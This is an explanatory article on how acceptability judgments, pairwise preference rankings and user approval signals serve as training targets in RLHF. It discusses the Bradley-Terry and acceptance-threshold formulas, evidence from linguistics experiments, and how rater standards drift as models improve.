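# Acceptability judgments and preference rankings as training targets for AI

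## Accepting, preferring and approving as training signals

A language model first learns to continue text from the internet. Its developers then train it to answer requests usefully, but for much of that work they have no formula for a good answer. Software can check a sum, but it has no comparable test for the tone of a condolence letter. Developers therefore collect judgments from people, or from AI models that stand in for people, and train the model on those. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

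A rater, meaning anyone who judges a model's output, reads a prompt (the user's request) and one or more responses to it. The rater may then say whether a response is good enough, which of two responses is better, or whether he or she likes a response. In experiments on ordinary goods and choices, economists and psychologists have found that what people will accept, what they choose and what they say they approve of often differ. It is disputed whether the same happens when people judge AI output, and whether it changes the trained model.

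### Three questions and where raters meet them

An acceptability judgment is a yes-or-no answer to whether one response, considered on its own, is good enough. The person says yes when the response's quality is above their acceptance threshold. In a comparison, a person chooses the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a preference ranking is an ordering built from such choices. Stated approval is an expression of liking or endorsement, such as a thumbs-up, that doesn't commit the person to anything.

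Ratings are similar to acceptability judgments. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a sample scale from 1 to 5 on which 3 means "acceptable, but nothing special". Treating ratings of 3 or higher as acceptable and lower ratings as unacceptable would turn each one into a yes-or-no judgment.

Paid annotators mostly make comparisons. They see two responses side by side and mark the better one, often with a grade such as "slightly better". Some projects ask for longer rankings. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine responses to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. Developers buy this work from specialist contractors. A fairly small contract costs about $500,000, according to Lambert, and a typical one lasts about six weeks.

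A comparison between two responses doesn't show whether either is good. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) criticize the field for often treating the chosen response as a desirable one anyway. They propose adding an outside option, which allows a choice of none of the responses. One public dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, included the label "Neither response is valid", but its makers used it only to clean the data, dropping those examples before training.

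Approval comes mostly from buttons inside products. In Meta's AI chatbot, users can press and hold a message to leave a heart, the "Love" reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one, often as a warm way to close a conversation. A missing heart is poor evidence of disapproval, because most users who don't leave one simply do nothing. Some companies collect both approval and comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side choices when it tests a new model on a small number of users, and in April 2025 it also used the thumbs ratings as a training signal for an update to GPT-4o.

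The code editor Cursor predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reports over 400 million requests a day. Pressing Tab is a more consequential kind of approval, because it puts the code into the file and the programmer then has to live with it or undo it. It is still an imperfect acceptability judgment, because the programmer also weighs the suggestion against the trouble of typing something else. For its coding agent, which carries out whole tasks, Cursor tracks whether the agent's edits stay in the code and whether users send dissatisfied follow-up messages, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026).

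Developers also put these questions to language models acting as judges. The judge either compares two responses and picks the better one, or scores a single response. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) links the paired format with preference collection and the single-response format with tasks that need an absolute standard, such as grading a student's mathematics. In the paired format, the judge may favour a response because of its position, and *EvoRS* (2026) describes this format as the more expensive of the two.

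Developers can use all of these signals to train a single model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked pairs of responses by how engaging they were and answered yes-or-no questions about particular faults, such as whether the character had refused a harmless request. Users of the live product reacted with thumbs and hearts.

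### Two formulas and an example

The standard formula for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden quality, and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the gap between them:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two responses to the same prompt, P is the probability that a rater picks A, and r(A) and r(B) are numerical scores for the quality of each response, which may be negative. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) with e ≈ 2.718, turns the quality gap r(A) − r(B) into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, a large positive gap gives nearly 1, and a large negative gap gives nearly 0. The model allows for inconsistent raters, who sometimes pick the worse response, most often when the two are close in quality.

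For acceptability judgments the second response drops out and a threshold takes its place:

P(yes to A) = σ(r(A) − t)

Here t is the acceptance threshold, in the same units as r. A rater accepts a response exactly at the threshold half the time. Rho and Lee derive this formula by treating rejection as another option with its own quality, so a rater who judges a single response is in effect comparing it with having no response. They let the threshold vary with the prompt because a rater may accept a poem with small errors but reject a factual answer with similar ones. The formula is also the simplest case of an older statistical method for ratings, which uses several thresholds to divide one hidden score into ordered levels. Accepting or rejecting a response involves only two levels, so it needs only one threshold. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes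 the general method.

Suppose three responses to one prompt have qualities of 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5, and a rater's threshold is 1.5. The first response exceeds the threshold by 0.5, and σ(0.5) is 0.62. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a more lenient rater.

| Response | Quality r | Chance of a yes, t = 1.5 | Chance of a yes, t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
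| Second | 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Third | −0.5 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

In a comparison, the first response has a probability of σ(2.0 − 1.0), or 0.73, of beating the second. The second has a probability of 0.82 of beating the third, even though the stricter rater would reject the second more often than not.

Adding 10 to all three qualities leaves every gap the same, so every comparison comes out as before. But the chance of a yes rises to nearly 1 for all three responses, unless the threshold also moves up by 10. Comparisons therefore determine the distances between responses but not the zero point of the scale, a property of the Bradley-Terry model that Lambert notes. This is why comparisons alone cannot locate the threshold.

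### Level and order

Two methods of asking differ in level if they set different thresholds for acceptability. The two raters in the table differ in this way. They put the responses in the same order, but the stricter one will probably reject the second response and the lenient one will probably accept it.

Two methods differ in order if they rank the same responses differently. For example, users might give more thumbs-up to the second response than to the first, perhaps because its tone is warmer, while annotators who compare the two prefer the first. Changing a shared threshold t cannot produce this result. The logistic function always increases, so under the acceptance formula the higher-quality response is more likely to be accepted for any t. An order disagreement therefore means that either the two methods measure different qualities or the threshold differs between responses.

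A level can also shift without any change in opinion. Because hearts are so rare, Han and colleagues built a dataset in which 10% of the messages had one, a hundred times the natural rate. Under Rho and Lee's correction for resampled data, a change of that size adds about 4.7 to r(A) − t for every response. The order of the responses doesn't change, but the scores no longer give the real chance of a heart.

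### From judgments to a trained model

The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Training raises the probability of some responses and lowers that of others, based on the judgments.

Developers usually do so through a reward model, a second model trained on human or AI judgments to score responses. Given a prompt and a response, it outputs one number, an estimate of r. For comparisons, developers adjust the reward model to maximize the probability of the raters' choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. If it scores two responses 2.0 and 1.0 and the rater picked the first, the formula gives that choice a probability of 0.73, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, 0.31. If the rater picked the second, the penalty would be 1.31, and the adjustment would push the two scores together. The procedure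 for yes-or-no labels is the same but uses the acceptance formula, and the reward model usually learns r − t as a single number rather than learning r and t separately.

Then the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the responses that scored well. Developers generally penalize the policy for straying too far from the starting model. They can also combine several reward models. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, both learned from annotators' comparisons, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for a model that predicted heart reactions. Nie and colleagues also made comparisons their main signal, because users' reactions stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Of the reactions they tried to predict, they kept only two, giving a thumbs-up and continuing the conversation, and used those predictions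 to select training examples.

Judgments can also train the policy without a reward model. Raheja and Pochhi's survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) covers two well-known methods of this kind. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses, while Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses single responses marked good or bad.

Cursor's method is even more direct, since the programmer's own reaction is the reward. In the company's simplified account, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so showing it is better than showing nothing only when p is above 25%. If the three responses in the table were code suggestions, the model would show only the first two with the stricter rater, but would also show the third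 with the lenient one, since it just qualifies at 27%. A disagreement about level can therefore change what a model does even when the raters agree on the order. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and other factors. Cursor reports that the model it trained this way makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an accept rate 28% higher.

Other training methods may reduce or erase a difference in level or order between two sets of labels, so models trained on those labels will not necessarily differ.

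### Reference points and four views

Research on human choice gives reason to expect such gaps. Reference dependence means that people value options by their distance from a reference point (the state or standard against which they see a gain or a loss) rather than by their absolute level. The endowment effect is the finding that people ask more to give up something, such as the coffee mug in the classic experiments, than they would pay to get it. Status quo bias is the tendency to favour an option because it is the current or default one.

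A rater who compares two responses can judge each against the other, but a rater who sees only one must judge it against something else, perhaps the last response they read or what the product usually delivers. There are four differing views on how much this matters for training.

One view is that acceptability judgments and comparisons measure a single scale of quality, so they differ in level but agree on order, apart from noise. Another is that comparisons give the steadier target, because a rater's threshold for acceptability drifts and a choice between two responses does not depend on it. Others hold that only acceptability judgments can show whether a response is good enough, since the winner of a comparison may be merely the less bad of two failures. The most sceptical view is that people work out part of their preference while answering, so a different question can yield a different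 order.

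## The view that both kinds of label measure one scale

A rater who judges a response acceptable and a rater who prefers it to another may both be reporting how good it is. If so, acceptability judgments and preference rankings are noisy measurements of the same quality.

The theoretical case for this view comes from robotics. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of human feedback, from spoken instructions to pressing the off switch, as choices from a set of options, which is sometimes implicit. For example, a person who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that the person preferred stopping it to letting it continue.

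### Acceptance as a comparison with a standard

To read feedback in this way, a developer has to specify which options the person had and which behaviour each option stands for. Jeon and colleagues then assume that people usually, but not always, choose the better option:

P(choosing c) = e^(βr(c)) / (the sum of e^(βr) over all the options)

Here r(c) is the quality of the behaviour that option c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. The choice is random when β is 0 and is almost always the best option when β is very high. With two options, A and B, the formula reduces to σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), which is the Bradley-Terry formula when β is 1.

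Approval looks harder to fit in, because a person who rewards or punishes a robot sees only one behaviour. The simplest approach would treat the reward as a score of +1 and the punishment as −1. But people reward and punish a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations, so Jeon and colleagues take a reward as a choice of what the robot did and a punishment as a choice of what the person had expected. An acceptability judgment becomes a comparison by the same steps:

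1. The rater sees response A alone and can say yes or no.
2. A yes stands for A, and a no stands for E, the response that the rater expected or had in mind as a standard.
3. The choice formula gives P(yes to A) = e^(βr(A)) / (e^(βr(A)) + e^(βr(E))).
4. Dividing the top and bottom by e^(βr(A)) turns this into σ(β(r(A) − r(E))).

With β = 1, this is the acceptance formula from the previous section, and the quality of the imagined standard is the threshold t.

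If the standard stays the same, the yes rates predict how often one response will beat another. In the earlier example, the strict rater accepted the first response with a probability of 0.62 and the second with 0.38. The log-odds of these probabilities, log(p / (1 − p)), are 0.5 and −0.5. They differ by 1.0, so the predicted chance that the first response beats the second is σ(1.0), or 0.73. If raters are more reliable in one task than in the other, so that β differs, the prediction will be too far from 0.5 or too close to it, but still on the correct side.

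The better response still gets a higher average if the threshold varies between raters or over time, as long as both responses are judged against the same mix of thresholds. This is because it has the higher chance of a yes at every threshold. If the mixes differ, the order can reverse. Suppose raters happen to read the better response after a run of excellent ones, which raises their threshold to 2.5, and the worse response after a run of poor ones, which lowers it to 0.5. The chances of a yes are then 0.38 for the better response and 0.62 for the worse one. Showing the responses in random order prevents this.

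A developer who accepts this view can train one reward model on both kinds of label. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the observed choices, whatever their type, and look for the reward that makes the product largest. The acceptability judgments make it possible to locate the threshold, which can't be done from comparisons alone.

Jeon and colleagues don't expect the method to suit every type of feedback. They also warn that wrongly guessing the implicit options a person was choosing between can lead to a wrong reward. For acceptability judgments, the guess is about a standard that exists only in the rater's mind. The derivation therefore shows that the two kinds of label could share a scale, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

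### Evidence from linguistics

The best human evidence comes from linguistics, where "acceptability judgment" means a judgment of whether a sentence sounds natural or well formed. Linguists use these judgments as evidence about grammar. They have long argued over how to collect them, so they have tested the same sentences in several formats.

In *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) drew 150 sentences at random from those marked as faulty in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* between 2001 and 2010. They paired each with a similar sentence that was supposed to be better, and wrote eight versions of each pair with different words. They recruited 936 people online, 312 for each of three tasks. One group rated single sentences from 1 to 7. Another gave each sentence a number relative to a reference sentence worth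 100 (magnitude estimation). The third saw both sentences of a pair and chose the more acceptable one.

One pair was a duplicate, which left 149. People favoured the same sentence as the linguists in 144 pairs on the 7-point scale, 147 in magnitude estimation and 145 in the forced choices. The study's headline figure, 95% agreement, compares the forced choices with the linguists' published judgments, so it doesn't directly measure whether ratings and choices agree.

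In eight pairs, the forced choices did not confirm the linguists' order. In two of these, participants reversed the published order in all three tasks. For example, they preferred "There is likely a man to appear" to "There is likely to appear a man", although the linguist had marked the first as faulty. In two others, no task showed a difference. The formats disagreed with each other less often than participants disagreed with linguists. Choices and ratings favoured opposite sentences by a statistically significant margin in only one of the 149 pairs, and only some of the statistical tests showed it.

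*Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* (Langsford, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the formats also agree on the distances between sentences. The study took one pair from each of the 150 sources, 300 sentences in all, and analysed answers from four groups of 127 to 137 people. Two groups rated sentences on a five-point scale and chose between sentences paired at random. The other two did magnitude estimation and chose between the matched sentences. In both choice tasks, people could also call the two sentences equally acceptable.

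The researchers used Thurstone's model, an older relative of Bradley-Terry, to calculate a score for every sentence from the random pairings. These scores correlated with the average ratings at about 0.95. The ratings and choices compared here came from different people, and two groups doing the same task agreed about equally well, so switching from ratings to choices added no more variation than repeating the task with new people. Correlations between other formats were as low as 0.74, but the conflicts were mostly about the size of a difference, not its direction.

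Neither experiment included a yes-or-no question, but Lau, Clark and Lappin (2014) asked one in *Measuring Gradience in Speakers’ Grammaticality Judgements*. They used software to translate 500 English sentences into each of four languages (Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese) and back into English. With the originals, this gave them 2,500 sentences, ranging from fluent to incoherent. About 14 people judged each sentence as natural or unnatural, and about 10 rated it on a four-point scale. The average answers in the two formats correlated at 0.92. For 250 of the sentences, people also gave ratings on a 100-point slider, and these correlated with the yes-or-no answers at 0.93.

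Bader and Häussler (2009), in *Toward a model of grammaticality judgments*, likewise found a high correlation between magnitude estimates and quick yes-or-no answers. A third experiment, in which people answered yes or no without time pressure, gave similar results. They base their explanation on signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions from noisy evidence. It connects a graded impression of the sentence to a yes-or-no answer, much as the acceptance formula connects quality to acceptance.

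This evidence compares yes-or-no answers with ratings, and ratings with choices, but it doesn't compare yes-or-no answers with choices directly. If the correlations of 0.92 and 0.95 held for the same set of sentences, the yes rates and the choice-based scores would have to correlate at 0.75 or more. The correlation would be about 0.87 if the errors in the two comparisons were unrelated.

High correlations are also easier to obtain when the items differ greatly. Almost any question will distinguish fluent English from jumbled words, but developers often need to distinguish between two competent responses, and yes-or-no answers are less informative for that. In Lau and colleagues' data, noticeably more sentences received the highest possible average in the yes-or-no format than in the others. When everyone accepts two sentences, their yes rates are identical, even if a direct comparison could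 show that one is better.

### Near-ties and further raters

If the two labels differ only because of noise and thresholds, they should disagree about order mostly when responses are nearly equal in quality, and less often as more people judge each response. For comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts how quickly disagreements should become rarer. The table gives the chance that a majority of raters picks the worse of two responses, assuming they judge independently.

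| Quality gap | 1 rater | 11 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 37% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 20% | under 1% |
| 1.0 | 27% | 5% | under 0.1% |

Eleven raters are usually enough to rank two responses correctly when they differ by 1.0 on the scale, but even 101 raters will often get the order wrong when the difference is 0.2. The share of raters who judge a response acceptable has the same kind of sampling noise. A dataset with one label per response or pair will therefore show many cases where the two kinds of label disagree about order, even if both measure one scale.

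The sentence data mostly fit this prediction. Langsford and colleagues repeated their analysis with random subsets of their participants. In small subsets, the choices between matched sentences sometimes significantly favoured one sentence when the repeat of the task favoured the other. This never happened with the full sample. However, the full sample's choices contradicted the linguists on 14 matched pairs, while no other format contradicted them on more than two. For most of the 14, the other formats showed no clear difference, and the researchers prefer the explanation that the differences were real but too small for those formats to detect.

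One pair is harder to explain as a near-tie. Linguistic theory predicts that "There are leaves burnt" is more acceptable than "There are leaves green", and people judged it so when the sentences were shown separately. People who saw the two together chose "green". Langsford and colleagues suggest that the side-by-side display drew attention to the only words that differed, and that people chose "green" because they associate it with leaves. If so, the comparison changed what people were judging, and more raters would only confirm the disagreement between the formats. This evidence is weak, because a separate group of participants showed no clear preference.

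*In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* (Langsford, Stephens and colleagues, 2019) reports a later experiment designed to separate two scales. The analysis used ratings from 189 people, who judged some sentences on how natural they sounded and others on whether they followed the rules of grammar. On a scale from 0 to 5, agreement errors scored 0.6 to 0.8 points higher for naturalness than for grammar, while sentences with several clauses nested inside one another scored about 0.4 points lower for naturalness. A uniform shift of the threshold cannot explain both differences, because they go in opposite directions.

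Even so, the two sets of ratings could depend on a single quality if one always rose with the other, perhaps along a curve. The researchers tested for this with state-trace analysis, which compares the order of the items under the two questions and allows for sampling noise. The result was consistent with a single quality, but in their simulations the test often missed a second one when its correlation with the first was above 0.9. There could therefore be two closely related qualities, and ranking by one could still put some competent responses in a different order than ranking by the other.

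Sentences are probably an easy case for the one-scale view. They vary largely on one dimension, how well formed they sound, and Sprouse et al. and Langsford et al. both used matched pairs that hold most of the wording constant. But AI responses to the same prompt can differ in accuracy, warmth, length and caution at once. Suppose response A scores 2 for accuracy and 0 for warmth, while B scores 1 and 2. A rater who gives accuracy 80% of the weight and warmth 20% values A at 1.6 and B at 1.2. With equal weights, A is worth 1.0 and B 1.5. If reading responses side by side changes the weights in this way, the two kinds of label will order the responses differently, and changing the threshold or adding raters will not fix it.

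Results outside linguistics give some reason to doubt that both kinds of label measure one scale. Bansal and co-authors found that ratings and rankings of AI responses often conflict, and economists have found only a weak correlation between the prices at which people would buy and sell the same thing.

### What training recovers when no single scale fits

Comparison data alone can show that a single scale is wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, quality gaps add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, both gaps are 1.0, so the gap between A and C must be 2.0, which means A beats C 88% of the time. Raters' choices may not fit this pattern.

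Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what a reward model learns in that case. They start from the actual share of raters who prefer one response to the other in each pair. A single score can reproduce these shares exactly only if every response can be assigned a positive number such that, for every pair, the ratio of wins to losses equals the ratio of the two numbers. If no such numbers exist, training moves toward the scores whose predicted shares are closest to the actual ones, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between probability distributions. Pairs that appear more often in the data receive more weight.

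An extreme example is a cycle, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 70% to 30%. If the three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the reward model predicts an even split for every pair. If instead 80% of the comparisons are between A and B, with 10% for each of the other pairs, the best-fitting scores put A about 0.68 above B, with C halfway between them. The model predicts that A beats C 58% of the time, although raters prefer C 70% of the time. The raters' preferences are the same in both datasets, so the order that the model learns depends on how often the developer collects each pair.

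More data doesn't solve this problem. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on artificial comparisons. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted shares was 2.8 percentage points when a single score fitted the data and 6.6 points when none did. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so the remaining error came largely from forcing the preferences onto one scale. They also point out that a single score is guaranteed to fit if the winning and losing responses to a prompt come from independent sources, but not if someone produces the better response by editing the worse one.

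Yes-or-no answers can't form a cycle, because they rank responses by the share of people who said yes. When majority choices between pairs do form a cycle, the two kinds of label must disagree about at least one pair, however many people take part. A developer can still fit one reward to both, as Jeon and colleagues propose, but the result will be a compromise that depends partly on how many labels of each kind the dataset contains.

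## The view that comparisons give the steadier target

A developer who fits one reward to both kinds of label still has to decide which kind to buy more of. The case for comparisons is that a rater's strictness doesn't affect which response wins. Some raters are stricter than others, and the same rater may be stricter on some days than on others. A yes-or-no answer therefore depends on both the rater's strictness and the quality of the response. A comparison avoids this problem because the rater is equally strict with both responses.

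Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made an early version of this argument in *Optimizing with comparisons*, a post on the website Arbital. He imagined rating a single action of an AI system from 0 to 1 and found this hard, because the answer depended on what the system was capable of and what else it could have done. Saying which of two actions was better seemed much easier. Useful ratings must also be sensitive enough to give the system an incentive to make slight improvements and consistent enough that variation in the rater's scores doesn't swamp those improvements, and these two demands conflict.

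Christiano expected comparisons to be especially useful early in training, when every output is poor. Suppose a rater's threshold is 1 and two responses have qualities of −3 and −4. The rater accepts them with probabilities of 0.018 and 0.007, so nearly every label is a rejection and the labels hardly distinguish the responses. A rater who compares them picks the better one with probability 0.73.

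When comparisons form a cycle, Christiano proposed treating the comparison as a game in which two players each choose a response, and a player wins if the rater prefers their response. The system should then play the minimax equilibrium, a mix of responses that no alternative beats on average. In the earlier 70-to-30 cycle, the equilibrium gives each of the three responses a third of the time. Christiano said no other solution could be sensible, but allowed that this one might not be sensible either.

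In 2017, Christiano and five co-authors used comparisons to train AI in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a forerunner of today's RLHF. People watched pairs of clips, a second or two long, of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the better clip. The researchers reported that in some domains comparisons were easier for people to give than scores and just as useful for learning what people wanted. They also tested both formats with labels computed from each task's true reward. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, probably because the rewards varied so much in size, while neither format was consistently better for Atari. Because the computed labels followed a fixed standard, this test supports comparisons for a reason other than drifting thresholds.

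### How the threshold cancels

Suppose a strict rater has a threshold of 2 and a lenient one has a threshold of 0. The strict rater reads a response with a quality of 1.5 and accepts it with probability σ(1.5 − 2), or 0.38. The lenient rater reads a response with a quality of 0.5 and accepts it with probability σ(0.5 − 0), or 0.62. If many strict raters label the first response, many lenient raters label the second, and the developer pools their labels, the worse response will have the higher acceptance rate.

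If either rater compares the two responses, the threshold t drops out:

(1.5 − t) − (0.5 − t) = 1.0

The rater picks the better response with a probability of σ(1.0), or 0.73, whatever the value of t.

If both raters read both responses equally often, the yes-or-no labels give the right order, with average yes rates of 0.60 and 0.40. If both raters had a threshold of 1, the gap would be wider, with rates of 0.62 and 0.38. With the narrower gap, the developer has to buy about 60% more labels to be equally sure of the order. But when strict raters mostly read the better response, as in the original example, more labels only make the developer more confident in the wrong order.

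### Accuracy for the same amount of reading

Signal detection theory gives the size of the advantage under simple assumptions. Suppose half of all responses are good, with an average quality of 1, and half are poor, with an average quality of 0. The rater's impression of each response is its quality plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. The rater's sensitivity is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which here is 1.

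| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Choosing between a good and a poor response | 76% |
| Yes or no, with the best threshold | 69% |
| Yes or no, with the threshold off by one unit | 62% |

When comparing two responses, the rater picks the one that made the better impression. The good response's impression exceeds the poor one's by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of √2 because both impressions contain error, so the rater picks the good response 76% of the time. For the yes-or-no question, the best threshold is 0.5, halfway between the two averages, and the rater answers correctly 69% of the time. With a threshold of 1.5, the rater correctly rejects 93% of poor responses but accepts only 31% of good ones, which averages to 62%.

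But a comparison requires reading two responses, and the table doesn't account for the extra reading. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two models is better, and one writes only the good responses while the other writes only the poor ones. With the best threshold, yes-or-no labels take about 8% more reading than comparisons to give an equally reliable answer. With the threshold off by one unit, they take about 75% more. Comparisons therefore help mostly by avoiding a badly placed threshold, and a developer who could keep the threshold in the right place would gain little from them. Rankings save some reading, but the six comparisons from a ranking of four responses are less informative than six separate ones because they all rest on the same four impressions.

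### Standards that move with what people have seen

Psychologists have long known that people judge an item partly by the other items around it. In 1965 Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory to describe how. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), summarize it as a combination of two measurements. The range value is the item's position between the lowest and highest values a person has seen. The frequency value is its rank among those items, which can be written as the share of them that fall below it. The judgment is a weighted average:

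judgment = w × (range value) + (1 − w) × (frequency value)

Suppose a rater has recently read responses ranging in quality from −1 to 3. A response of quality 1.0 is in the middle of that range, so its range value is 0.5. If half of the recent responses were worse, its frequency value is also 0.5, and so is the judgment. If poor responses then become rarer, so that only 20% of the recent ones were worse, but the range stays the same, the judgment falls to 0.35 when the range and frequency values have equal weight. A rater who says yes to anything above 0.4 would now reject the same response they would have accepted before.

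*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on this kind of shift. In the first, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For one group, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The share stayed at 50% for the other group, who judged the dots the same way throughout.

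When examples of a category become rare, people widen the category, which the researchers call prevalence-induced concept change. They tried to prevent it by telling students that blue dots would become less common, asking them to judge the same dot the same way each time, and offering $10 to the five most consistent. The shift still occurred in every group, and it also occurred when blue dots suddenly became rare. When blue dots became more common, students narrowed the category.

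Another experiment used something close to an acceptability judgment. Levari and colleagues wrote short proposals for scientific studies and had 361 people rate whether each should be allowed. They used the ratings to select 113 ethical proposals, 80 ambiguous ones and 80 unethical ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching but describe it as a remedy for itching. Then 84 students played the part of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals, one at a time. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. By the end, these students rejected ambiguous proposals more often than at the start, while students who saw a stable mix did not.

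Several later studies found the effect again, though not in everyone. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020) repeated the dot and ethics tasks with 60 younger and 60 older adults. When blue dots became rare, the share of younger adults who called one mostly purple dot blue rose from 19% to 73%. Among older adults, it rose from 30% to 58%. In the ethics task, only the younger adults shifted significantly. The share of them who rejected one borderline proposal rose from 33% to 50%. The 2025 conference abstract *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* describes two more replications of the colour task, with results that range-frequency theory could predict.

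Some attempts to replicate the effect have also failed. Clearer Thinking, which runs replications of psychology studies, repeated an experiment in which women judged whether pictured bodies were overweight as thin bodies became more common. The original study found a shift in judgments among 419 women, but the replication, with 201, found no significant shift. Clearer Thinking attributes this mainly to the design, which included few bodies in the range where a shift was most likely, so the result is weak evidence against the effect. In March 2026 a researcher wrote on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page, which is used to recruit collaborators for new replications, that a student under their supervision had failed to replicate the first dot experiment online. The student's study is unpublished, and an earlier online experiment had found the shift.

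That earlier experiment also showed that the direction of the shift depends on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, analysed the answers of 51 people who judged dots both with and without feedback on whether each answer was right. When the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback, as in the original study, but fewer with it.

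Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often and compensate. People with feedback notice their errors instead. When blue dots are rare, most of those errors come from calling a purple dot blue, so people become more reluctant to say "blue". The same thing happens in searches for rare dangers. In an earlier experiment with simulated airport X-rays, people missed many more guns and knives when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%.

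### Raters of an improving model

As a model improves, its raters see fewer bad responses, much as the students on the ethics board saw fewer unethical proposals. If raters react the same way, they will begin to reject borderline responses they would once have accepted.

Devine and colleagues used a formula by their co-author Robert Wilson that describes such a drift judgment by judgment. The chance that a person calls a dot blue depends on the dot and on running totals of recent dots and of the person's recent answers. Recent blue dots make the answer "blue" less likely, while recent "blue" answers make it more likely because people tend to repeat themselves. This is the acceptance formula with a threshold that changes after every item.

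A simplified version shows what could happen to the labels. A rater's threshold is t = 0.5 + 0.5m, where m is the average quality of the responses the rater has recently read. The threshold is 0.5 early in training, when m is 0, and 1.5 later, when m is 2.

| Quality of response | Chance of a yes, early | Chance of a yes, later |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

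Within each period, the yes rates rank the responses correctly. But if the developer pools the labels, an early response of quality 1.0 has a higher yes rate than a later one of quality 1.5. A reward model trained on both periods would learn to score the worse response higher, unless it could distinguish the periods. Randomizing the order of responses solves the problem within one batch, but it can't help across periods because the later responses didn't exist when the early raters were working.

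The yes rate would also understate progress. The average response's chance of acceptance rises from 38% to 62%, but it would have reached 82% with a fixed threshold of 0.5. If the threshold rose as much as the average quality, the yes rate would never change, and a model that started below a developer's 90% requirement for release would never meet it, however much it improved. Comparisons avoid this problem if raters see old and new responses side by side. Comparisons made only within each batch don't, because they don't show whether one batch is better than another.

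Whether a rising threshold is a mistake depends on what is being judged. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a radiologist shouldn't count more things as tumours because tumours have become rare. By the same reasoning, a developer might welcome stricter judgments of prose style as models improve, but would want the threshold for dangerous medical advice to stay fixed.

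The drift may be weaker for AI output than for dots. Devine and colleagues note that the original effect was smallest in the ethics task, where about five seconds passed between items, compared with less than one second for the dots. Judgments outside the laboratory are often hours or days apart, and they say the effect of such gaps still needs testing. Raters of long AI responses work more slowly than students judging dots, and none of these experiments used AI responses. Labels may also change during training for a separate reason, which is that people may grade a learner against its own earlier behaviour, regardless of how many bad examples they have seen.

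Software trained on the labels won't necessarily drift in the same direction as people. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network to sort numbers into high and low, first with an equal mix and then with only 10% high. When tested on a sequence that included this change, it recognized all the low numbers but only 61% of the high ones. It therefore favoured the common category, whereas people favour the rare one. A reward model that has seen few bad responses might likewise be too lenient, but the network had only one memory unit, so it is weak evidence about large models.

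### Ways to hold the threshold still

Defenders of acceptability judgments can reply that a developer can measure a moving threshold, or stop it from moving. One way is to use anchors, which are responses of known quality. The simplest method is to show raters a few good and bad responses before they start, but this probably isn't enough. In control experiments by Lyu and colleagues, giving people examples of the category made no difference to the shift.

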